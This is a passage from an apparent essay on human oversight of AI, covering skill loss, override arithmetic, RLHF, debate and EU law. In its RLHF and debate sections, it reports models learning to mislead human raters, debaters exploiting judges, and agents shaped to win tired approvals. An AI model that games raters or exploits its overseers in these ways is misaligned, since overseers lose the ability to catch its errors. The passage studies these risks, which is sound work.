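Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Sharma and colleagues don't consider someone with GPS less empowered for having lost the ability to navigate by the stars. Similarly, a physician who has forgotten a drug's usual dose can look it up before approving an AI's prescription.

A skill that people no longer need for the task may still help them check the machine. Far from land, a sailor who can navigate by the stars might notice a GPS error that another sailor would probably miss. Losing the skill matters for oversight if it was the person's only independent way of noticing an error.

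Using an assistant can also improve a doctor's own skill. When software marks a polyp that a beginner was about to miss, the beginner can still look at it and learn from it. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, and their rate afterwards was higher than at the start. However, the three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did very few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. When Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between the doctors, almost none of the lasting gain remained. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unassisted detection rates did not fall after AI was introduced, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. Some of them would probably have improved over three years anyway.

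Using an assistant could improve the ability to check, because developers with coding agents spend more of their time reviewing code and less writing it. This practice helps only if they find out when they were wrong. The operators Bainbridge described learned from seeing what their actions did to the plant, but a developer who approves a faulty change may not learn of the fault for months, if ever.

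Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a user can take time to judge a search result, but has to follow an agent's multi-step plan while the agent carries it out. This is a good reason to think overseeing an agent is harder to learn than judging search results, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it.

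### A trial that could settle the question

None of these studies directly measured whether long use made people worse at catching an AI's mistakes. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) notes that no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom. It measures how well developers recover from errors and whether they can explain or modify AI-written code, which is closer to what an overseer does.

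Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works one period with AI and one without, in random order. Such a trial would remove much of the doubt about patients and workload. But if AI causes a lasting loss of skill, doctors who start with it will carry that loss into their period without AI, and the trial will underestimate the harm. Randomly assigning doctors to work with or without the assistant for a year would be safer.

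Both groups would take the same tests at the start and the end. In one test they would do the task unaided, and in the other they would review AI output with planted errors. For colonoscopy, researchers could use recorded examinations and delete the software's marks from some of the polyps. They would also have to count false alarms, because someone who rejects everything the AI produces will catch every error. The main result would be:

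effect of long use = change in errors caught with the assistant − change in errors caught without it

Suppose both groups catch 70% of the planted errors at the start. After a year, the group with the assistant catches 55% and the comparison group catches 65%. The comparison group's 5-point drop must have another cause, such as a heavier workload, so 10 points of the assistant group's 15-point drop come from long use. The comparison group would need some training with the software before each test, or it might do badly because it doesn't know the AI's typical mistakes.

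The researchers should then take the assistant away and test the first group again after a few days and after a few months. If the doctors recover within days, they probably just got into the habit of searching less, but if they need months, they are probably relearning a skill.

Even this trial's results would apply only to people who had learned the job without AI. To find out whether trainees who have always had an assistant can learn to check it, researchers would have to follow them from the start of their training and compare them with others who first learn to work unaided.

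## What does a human check add when the checker relies on the same AI?

Suppose a physician has kept all her skills and notices half of her AI assistant's mistakes. Her check could still make diagnoses less accurate, because she will sometimes overturn a correct one. Whether her check improves accuracy depends on four numbers: the AI's error rate (e), the chance that she notices an error (d), the chance that her correction is right (c), and the chance that she overturns a correct output (o).

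net gain in accuracy = e × d × c − (1 − e) × o

The first term is the share of all cases she fixes, and the second is the share she makes wrong. In these examples, 80% of her corrections are right and she overturns 3% of correct diagnoses.

| AI's error rate | Errors she notices | Cases she fixes | Cases she spoils | Net gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 4.0% | 2.7% | +1.3 |
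| 2% | 50% | 0.8% | 2.9% | −2.1 |
| 10% | 20% | 1.6% | 2.7% | −1.1 |

If the physician notices half of the AI's errors, her check does as much good as harm when the AI is wrong in about 7% of cases. If the AI is wrong less often than that, her check does more harm than good, even though she is as skilled as before. If she relies on the AI so much that she notices only a fifth of its errors, the threshold rises to about 16%.

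Noticing an error and correcting it are separate skills, and the formula multiplies their success rates. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of US food-assistance payments in which an AI flags errors and people correct them, each with 80% success. When reviewers looked only at flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached their target whichever rate was lowered to 60%. A hospital that trains physicians to spot errors but gives them no time to work out the right diagnosis may therefore gain little.

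The formula also treats d as fixed, but reviewers tend to check less when they expect few errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer that checked drafts against companies' financial statements. When the researchers told it that the error rate was 3% instead of the true 30%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per draft. Nine lookups were enough to catch every planted error. A reviewer who stops checking altogether neither catches errors nor overturns correct outputs, so the check has no effect on accuracy.

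There are reasons to have a check besides accuracy. In the example with a 2% error rate, the physician wrongly overturns about 3.7 correct diagnoses for each error she corrects. Her check is still worthwhile if an uncorrected error does more than 3.7 times as much harm as a wrongly overturned diagnosis. Patients may also want a person who can explain the decision and answer for it. And some questions, such as whether a dying patient should have another round of chemotherapy, have no reference answer to check against. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, point out that people are by definition the better judges of what people prefer.

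### Sending people the right cases

A human check is more useful if people mainly see the cases the AI is likely to get wrong. Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried this on the task of judging whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI rater judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and individual people judged 75.1% correctly. The researchers measured the AI rater's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and taking the share of runs that agreed.

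A majority vote of human raters replaced the AI's verdict on the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences and the human majority on 71.3%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The AI's error rate, e in the formula, was about 40% for the cases people saw, compared with 12% for the whole set.

This works only to the extent that the AI's confidence reliably indicates whether it is right. The figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, more than half of them in sentences that it was confident about and that no person would have checked.

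### When the checker shares the AI's blind spots

If two independent checks each miss 20% of errors, together they miss 4%. But if the second check misses 80% of the errors the first one missed, together they miss 16%. The second check then catches only a fifth of the errors that got past the first, instead of four fifths.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives limits on how often two AI models will both get a case wrong when one checks the other. That share can't exceed the better model's error rate, and it can't fall below the product of the two rates unless the models tend to fail on different cases. For two checks that each miss 20%, the limits are 20% and 4%. A modest correlation of 0.25, about the level the paper reports for errors in models' outputs, would raise the joint miss rate from 4% to 8%.

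A human reviewer may be more independent than a second AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that people and generative models learn from different data in different ways, and so tend to fail differently. But it says the independence of a particular person from a particular machine should be measured. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes comparing clinicians' and AI systems' errors on the same cases, and cites mammography, where lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI.

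An assistant can increase this overlap by choosing what evidence the person sees. An AI that overlooks a drug in a patient's record may get the diagnosis wrong and also leave the drug out of its summary. Say the physician would catch half of the AI's errors if she read the full record, but in 60% of the cases where the diagnosis is wrong, the summary omits the fact that would reveal the error. She then catches half of the remaining 40%, or only 20% of the errors. This turns her gain of 1.3 points into a loss of 1.1. A hospital that tested her on full records would not discover the loss.

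But evidence chosen by an AI doesn't always mislead people. Jain and colleagues also gave raters different parts of the AI's output on the 280 difficult sentences.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Clearly lower than without help |

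Raters shown only the evidence did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. A majority vote of these raters on the difficult sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. But the quotations came word for word from web pages, and raters could do their own research. A physician with only a summary has neither safeguard.

The benefit also disappeared as the raters gained experience. In a later round, they were right 82.7% of the time when working alone, and the evidence no longer helped them. Seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate on the difficult sentences.

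### When do people with AI beat either alone?

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine experiments from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

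An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, helps explain the loss. Margondai and colleagues report that human-AI combinations outperformed both the person and the AI alone when the person was better than the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). The override formula predicts this pattern, because a more accurate AI leaves the person fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to change wrongly. In the newer analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the studies also differed in other ways.

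Conversation with the AI may also help. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. It estimates that accuracy rose by 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 16 with a much weaker model that scored lower than people working alone. People improved even on questions the AI couldn't answer by itself, so they weren't simply copying it.

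Riedl and Weidmann also analysed an older experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice from an AI and couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people alone.

Even a checker who can question the AI doesn't always improve on its answers. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people discussed questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban with a language model. The model alone was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 55% before the conversation and 71% after it, so they would have done better by always accepting the model's answer.

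The researchers had chosen subjects that participants were unlikely to know. They also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging study and found that its participants had probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model didn't, as a physician who has examined the patient does.

### When a missed error becomes a reward

Developers also use human judgment to train AI. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If a rater misses an error, training rewards the model for it and may make the model more likely to repeat it.

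We can use the same d and o to measure how much incentive the model has to be right. Suppose the model gets one point whenever a rater approves an answer, and raters reject every error they notice. A correct answer gets a point with probability 1 − o, and a wrong answer gets one with probability 1 − d.

extra reward for being right = (1 − o) − (1 − d) = d − o

With the physician's figures, the extra reward for a correct answer is 0.47 if raters notice half of the errors and 0.17 if they notice a fifth. It disappears if d falls to o. Well before then, training may favour convincing wrong answers if they are easier to produce than correct ones.

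*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which this seemed to happen. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

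Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the training (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The software had cut the passages so short that in about 87% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer, and the reward model didn't see the passage. The reward could therefore depend only on whether an answer sounded plausible, not on whether it was true.

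The three researchers corrected one of the question-answering setups and used a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the tests with human raters, and they accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. But the original figures are a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF creates that incentive.

### Using AI to help the raters

Raters can't check everything that models now produce, so researchers are trying to help them with more AI. One method is to have a model write a *critique* that points out possible flaws in an answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the founding results. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues found that critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and in 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues found the same for computer code, including bugs that people had planted.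 The critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist, which could lead a rater to reject a correct answer. According to Jain and colleagues, McAleese's critic outperformed individual people, but a person working with it did no better than the critic alone.

*Recursive reward modelling* gives human raters several layers of AI help. A rater judging a long report on a new drug might have one assistant check the statistics and another check the chemistry. People have trained each assistant by rating its work on that narrower task, perhaps with help from simpler assistants, so the process still depends on human judgment. But if the assistants and the report's author are versions of the same model, they may all overlook the same flaw.

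In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Its supporters hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, so that a judge who doesn't know the subject can still find the truth. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions with 507 people. The questions covered unfamiliar science and technology, and about half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%, when participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

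Each question had two answers, so an accuracy of 57.6% is not much better than chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

AI judges benefited less consistently. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but reduced the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. When seven copies of one model discussed a debate, their accuracy didn't improve, but panels of seven that mixed models improved from 58% to 64%, as we would expect if copies share errors that other models can correct.

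Human judges also respond to style. In an experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about who had committed a crime in a detective story. When the researchers rewrote one side's arguments with tricks such as jargon, padding and logical fallacies, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it accused the real culprit.

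The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so typical rhetoric may have less effect. But training that rewarded debaters for winning would select for persuasive tricks in a similar way. Carro and colleagues describe mixed results so far. In one recent study, debaters learned to exploit the judge, while another found that training with debate reduced such exploitation compared with a standard method that uses AI ratings.

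### How tired approvals could train the next agent

The approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe could also affect how developers train AI agents. A tired user approves a plan quickly because its explanation sounds fluent. The developer counts the approval as a success and trains the agent to get more approvals. The agent then writes more confident summaries, interrupts less often and simplifies its plans so they are easy to skim. The next user has fewer reasons to stop and think, so careless approvals become more common.

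Mitchell and colleagues warn that the human rater can become "the exploitable part of the reward channel". This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval but want correct work that someone has checked carefully. In the formula for the extra reward, each round lowers d, which reduces the agent's incentive to be right.

The loop is a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues don't show that it has happened in a particular product. The loop should be weaker where developers have another measure of success, such as tests that a program must pass. Replacing tired people with AI raters would remove the fatigue, but it would also remove a source of correction from outside the AI.

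Mitchell and colleagues accept training on people's preferences only if developers compare approvals with an independent measure of how good the oversight was. A developer could ask rested reviewers to recheck a random sample of approved plans without seeing the agent's summary. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so those reviewers may have less to inspect than before.

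## What does the law ask of a human overseer, and who is blamed when oversight fails?

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight. Almost all of them apply to the *provider*, the company that develops a high-risk AI system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it, rather than to the overseer. Both must equip the overseer for the job. After an accident, however, courts mostly apply older negligence and criminal law, which focuses on what the person at the controls did.

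### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or both. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| The overseer must be able to | For a physician with a diagnostic assistant, this could mean |
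|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that it does worse on rare diseases |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Knowing that a confident draft can sway her |
| Interpret its output correctly | Knowing what its "80% likely" refers to |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it | Entering her own diagnosis without asking permission |
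| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halting a message before it reaches the patient |

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) stresses that a human presence isn't enough, because Article 14 requires someone able to override the system. But "able" is ambiguous. A physician who can delete the AI's draft with one click is able to override it, though this does little for patients if she notices only a fifth of its errors. The word "effectively" favours a stricter reading, in which she must also have a fair chance of noticing when the draft needs overriding.

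The second row of the table comes from Article 14(4)(b), which names automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, no earlier EU law had explicitly named a cognitive bias. But providers only have to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, and awareness is a weak defence. Both the trained physicians in Qazi's trial and the pilots with the false fire warning were susceptible to it.

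Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the law puts the duty on the wrong party. Automation bias occurs at the deployer, such as a hospital, whose workload and incentives the provider doesn't control. They ask whether the law should regulate the risk itself and not just require awareness of it. At a minimum, they want the technical standards for the Act to refer to current research on the bias.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. They can still make the same mistake, since both may be comparing a blurry face with the same lookalike that the system picked out. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the areas where a false match could do the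 most harm.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Article 26 sets no minimum time per case, although "support" could reasonably include enough time to read the file.

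Neither article fits AI agents easily. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people may have to set limits before an agent starts, because reacting to its actions may come too late. It is unclear who would be responsible for that. If reacting alone isn't effective enough, the paper reasons, Article 14 would still require providers to design for oversight in advance. (A developer's coding agent will usually escape these rules anyway, because ordinary programming isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.)

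None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI in listed areas, which, according to the National Law Review, include employment, credit and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

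Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private clinic could therefore buy a diagnostic assistant in July 2028 and use it for years without Article 14 applying to it. The same amendments weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support employees' learning about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that employees understand it sufficiently.

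### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of an older EU privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where they rely on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

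An organisation might try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what it knew about her, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

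The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could avoid Article 22 by describing its score as mere preparation. OQ then couldn't find out how her score was calculated, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to tell her and the bank generally wouldn't know.

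Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that a decision still falls under Article 22 when a human follows the score in almost every case. That is a fair account of the result, but the court reached it by identifying an earlier decision, made by another company. It didn't rule on how much thought a bank employee has to give each application. It is still an open question whether the same reasoning covers an employer who runs its own AI tool and has its own staff approve the results.

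Suppose it does, and a recruiter uses a tool that recommends rejecting 700 of 1,000 applicants. She rejects all 700, then interviews only 150 of the 300 it favoured. She has departed from the tool's advice in 15% of cases, which looks like independent judgment, but she never overrode a recommendation to reject. A low score meant rejection every time, much as it nearly always did for SCHUFA's borrowers. A regulator should therefore look at how often she follows the tool when it advises against someone.

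Even a rate of 100% wouldn't prove that the tool made the decision. She might have read every application first and reached the same conclusions. To find out, the employer could remove the score from a random sample of applications and see whether she rejects the same kinds of people.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would weaken what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped the idea. The wider amendments were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

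*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that Article 22 seems to require a human in the loop, while Article 14 requires effective oversight. A supervisor on the loop who catches bad decisions may therefore protect people better than an employee who signs off on every decision.

### How could a regulator test oversight?

Regulators can check fairly easily whether a system has a stop button, but it is much harder to find out whether its overseers would press it at the right moment. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two approaches, checklists and experiments.

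A checklist turns Article 14 into items for an auditor, such as whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes a check that an operator can take control at any time. For hiring tools, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes the question of whether a person steps in after each critical stage or only at the end. This matters because a recruiter who looks only at the finalists may never see an applicant whom the software filtered out at the first stage. But a company can satisfy every item on a checklist while its overseers miss most errors.

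In an experiment, overseers would work with the system for a set period while testers counted how many faulty outputs the overseers caught and how many good ones they wrongly changed. This is the better test by the standard of Gaube and colleagues, who judge oversight by the harm it prevents, but a precise result takes many cases. If an overseer catches 16 of 20 errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. With a system that errs in 2% of cases, it would take about 1,000 cases for 20 errors to occur naturally. Testers could plant errors to save time, but overseers who see errors more often than usual may become more alert.

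Langer and colleagues add that a result from one workplace may not apply to another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff. Some outputs also have no agreed right answer. For example, testers can't count the unfair rankings a recruiter missed until they define fairness, and definitions conflict. Laux and Ruschemeier see a similar obstacle to proving automation bias in court. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, for example by running experiments when a checklist gives unclear results.

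*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a company can meet at least part of its duty to keep records and still be unable to show that effective oversight was possible. For example, a log entry might show that a physician approved a diagnosis at 10:42, but not whether the facts that contradicted the diagnosis were on her screen.

Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement after the fact as the best one possible. Uncertainty could also discourage small businesses from using AI at all, because they can't afford a compliance department.

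### The moral crumple zone

In 2022 Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, published a survey of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that most people can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm and answer its critics by pointing to the human who checks it. If the algorithm then harms someone, the policy also makes it easier to blame that human instead of the agency that chose the algorithm or the company that sold it.

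Green would put the burden on institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would be able to review the case. His critique applies most strongly to rules that only require a person to be present. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so in principle it already meets part of his objection. Whether it does so in practice depends on the tests that Langer and colleagues find difficult. If auditors only complete checklists, Article 14 will give the same false reassurance as those weaker rules.

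The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system may similarly absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the plane. Public discussion focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on a design that had left them little practice at flying by hand and then gave them control in an emergency.

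The idea doesn't imply that the human did nothing wrong. A pilot can make a bad error and still receive more than a fair share of the blame. We have to ask what each party could have done to prevent the harm, including the managers and engineers who were nowhere near it. (This differs from the responsibility gap discussed earlier, in which nobody seems to deserve the blame.)

### Drivers who are supposed to watch

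After a road accident, the law can treat a company and its human overseer differently. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to take over if necessary, but had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019, but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

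The US National Transportation Safety Board also put Vasquez's inattention first in its explanation of the crash, but it found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency. The car's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in its test cars, which left Vasquez alone with a monitoring task that people are known to do badly. Vasquez had a plain duty to watch the road and was partly to blame, but nobody else got a criminal record.

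A civil jury can divide responsibility more finely. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached for it, and the car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much and let them use it on roads it wasn't designed for.

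In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The jury didn't accept that McGee's duty to pay attention freed Tesla from designing for inattentive drivers. It set compensation at $129 million, including about $43 million from Tesla, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

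Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, by contrast, the person in the driving seat becomes a *user-in-charge* while a government-authorised self-driving feature is on. The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how the car drives itself, such as speeding or running a red light. A government-approved company answers to regulators for the driving instead. The user must still be fit to drive, and must take over if the car signals them to and gives them enough time. The immunity ends when that time runs out.

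This law requires people to respond to an alarm, which they can do, but not to watch for hours in case something goes wrong. As a result, they no longer really oversee the driving. If the car fails to detect a problem, no alarm sounds, and the company has to bear the consequences.

A hospital could divide the work similarly by making physicians answerable only for cases that the AI flags as uncertain. But in the Google DeepMind experiment described earlier, more than half of the AI's errors were in sentences it was confident about. The arrangement would be fair to physicians, but it would be fair to patients only if the hospital or manufacturer paid for the unflagged errors.

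### Physicians who follow or reject the advice

Physicians currently have no such immunity. In most countries, a court judges them by the *standard of care*, which is what a reasonably competent physician would have done. The American legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that this standard makes it legally safest for physicians to use AI only to confirm the usual treatment. If an AI recommends an unusual dose and the patient is harmed, a physician who followed the recommendation may be liable, but one who gave the standard dose probably isn't, even if the AI was right.

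In 2021 Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, physicians who accepted the advice faced a lower risk of liability than those who rejected it. When the AI had recommended non-standard care, physicians who rejected it and gave standard care got no similar protection. This is one experiment with a written case, but if jurors judge the same way, physicians would have a legal reason to defer to the AI, which is the opposite of what Article 14 is for.

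Records of the AI's advice could add to the pressure. If an AI flags a possible bleed on a brain scan and the radiologist dismisses it, a patient's lawyer can later show the jury the flag. The jury is unlikely to see the false alarms that the radiologist correctly dismissed that week. A hospital that wants radiologists to use their own judgment could also keep a record of false alarms, so that a court can see how often the software flags a bleed that isn't there.

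The European Commission had proposed a directive to address the difficulty of proving fault when AI is involved. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that the Commission withdrew it in February 2025 and has not proposed a replacement. The paper adds that until the AI Act's high-risk duties begin, contracts will largely determine whether the human check behind an AI system is real. Injured patients are usually not parties to those contracts.

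### Who gets the blame, and who feels it?

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested how onlookers divide blame between people and machines. They analysed answers from 307 people, 103 from the US, 87 from Japan and 117 from Germany. Everyone read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was human for about half the participants and an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions" for the rest. Participants then rated the pilot's and the general's moral responsibility from 1 to 7.

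Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human pilot, and held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI. The general's ratings rose by 0.58 standard deviations in the US, 0.70 in Japan and 0.73 in Germany, which are medium-sized effects. The average rating for pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the AI and human cases. This suggests that blame moved up the chain of command without disappearing. Some blame stayed with the AI, though. In the US and Germany, its average rating was clearly above the midpoint of the scale, even though philosophers widely agree that machines can't deserve blame.

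The general still received less blame for the AI's crime than a human pilot did for the same act. Kneer and Christen also cite an experiment by Till Feier and colleagues in which people who delegated a task to a machine escaped punishment more easily than those who delegated it to a person. A commander or company might therefore benefit from being able to blame a machine.

The study used only one story and covered three wealthy countries. The general in the story dispatched the aircraft but wasn't monitoring the attack with a chance to stop it, so he resembles the agency in Green's critique more than Vasquez in the Uber car. To test Elish's idea directly, researchers would need to add a third character who was supposed to monitor the AI, and vary how much time that person had to intervene. If onlookers blamed that person as much with two seconds to intervene as with two minutes, that would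 be strong evidence of a moral crumple zone.

Overseers' own sense of responsibility is a separate matter. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. In each, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action, such as changing the flight path, or reject all the options. Depending on the group, a simulated AI either left all six actions available or greyed out some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. A correct action was always available in the first nine situations. In the last, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one crash.

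Participants with only one available action felt less morally responsible for a crash than those with more, felt less that they had caused it, and felt they understood the situation less well. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference. Greying out options improved participants' decisions only when it left them one option, and then the AI had in effect made the choice. Participants could still refuse that option, but did so in about 3% of decisions.

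The participants were volunteers without relevant expertise, and no real drone could hurt anyone. The questionnaire measured how responsible they felt, which may differ from how much others would blame them or how much blame they deserved. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening the overseer's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains.

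But no choice could have saved the drone in the final situation, and participants with several actions to choose from didn't know that. They apparently felt responsible because they had picked something. Faas and colleagues warn about "pseudo-choices", and their result shows why a company might be tempted to offer them. If it wants an overseer who will accept the blame, it may only need to leave a second button on the screen, whether or not the button does anything useful.

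## What does meaningful control require, and which measures supply it?

An overseer with a button that does nothing has responsibility but lacks what is usually called *meaningful human control*. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human action. The campaign group Article 36 argued that humans, "not computers and their algorithms", should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Many scholars and policymakers agreed, but they had no detailed account of what such control involves.

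They did agree that having a human present isn't enough. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who write about military technology, gave the example of a person whose whole job is to fire a weapon by pressing a button, by reflex, when a light goes on. The weapon can't fire without this person, so the person is in the loop but has nothing to base a decision on.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two conditions for such control. They started from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. A person with agoraphobia may see every reason to go out and help an injured stranger and still be unable to do it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied the same idea to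 people and machines working as one system.

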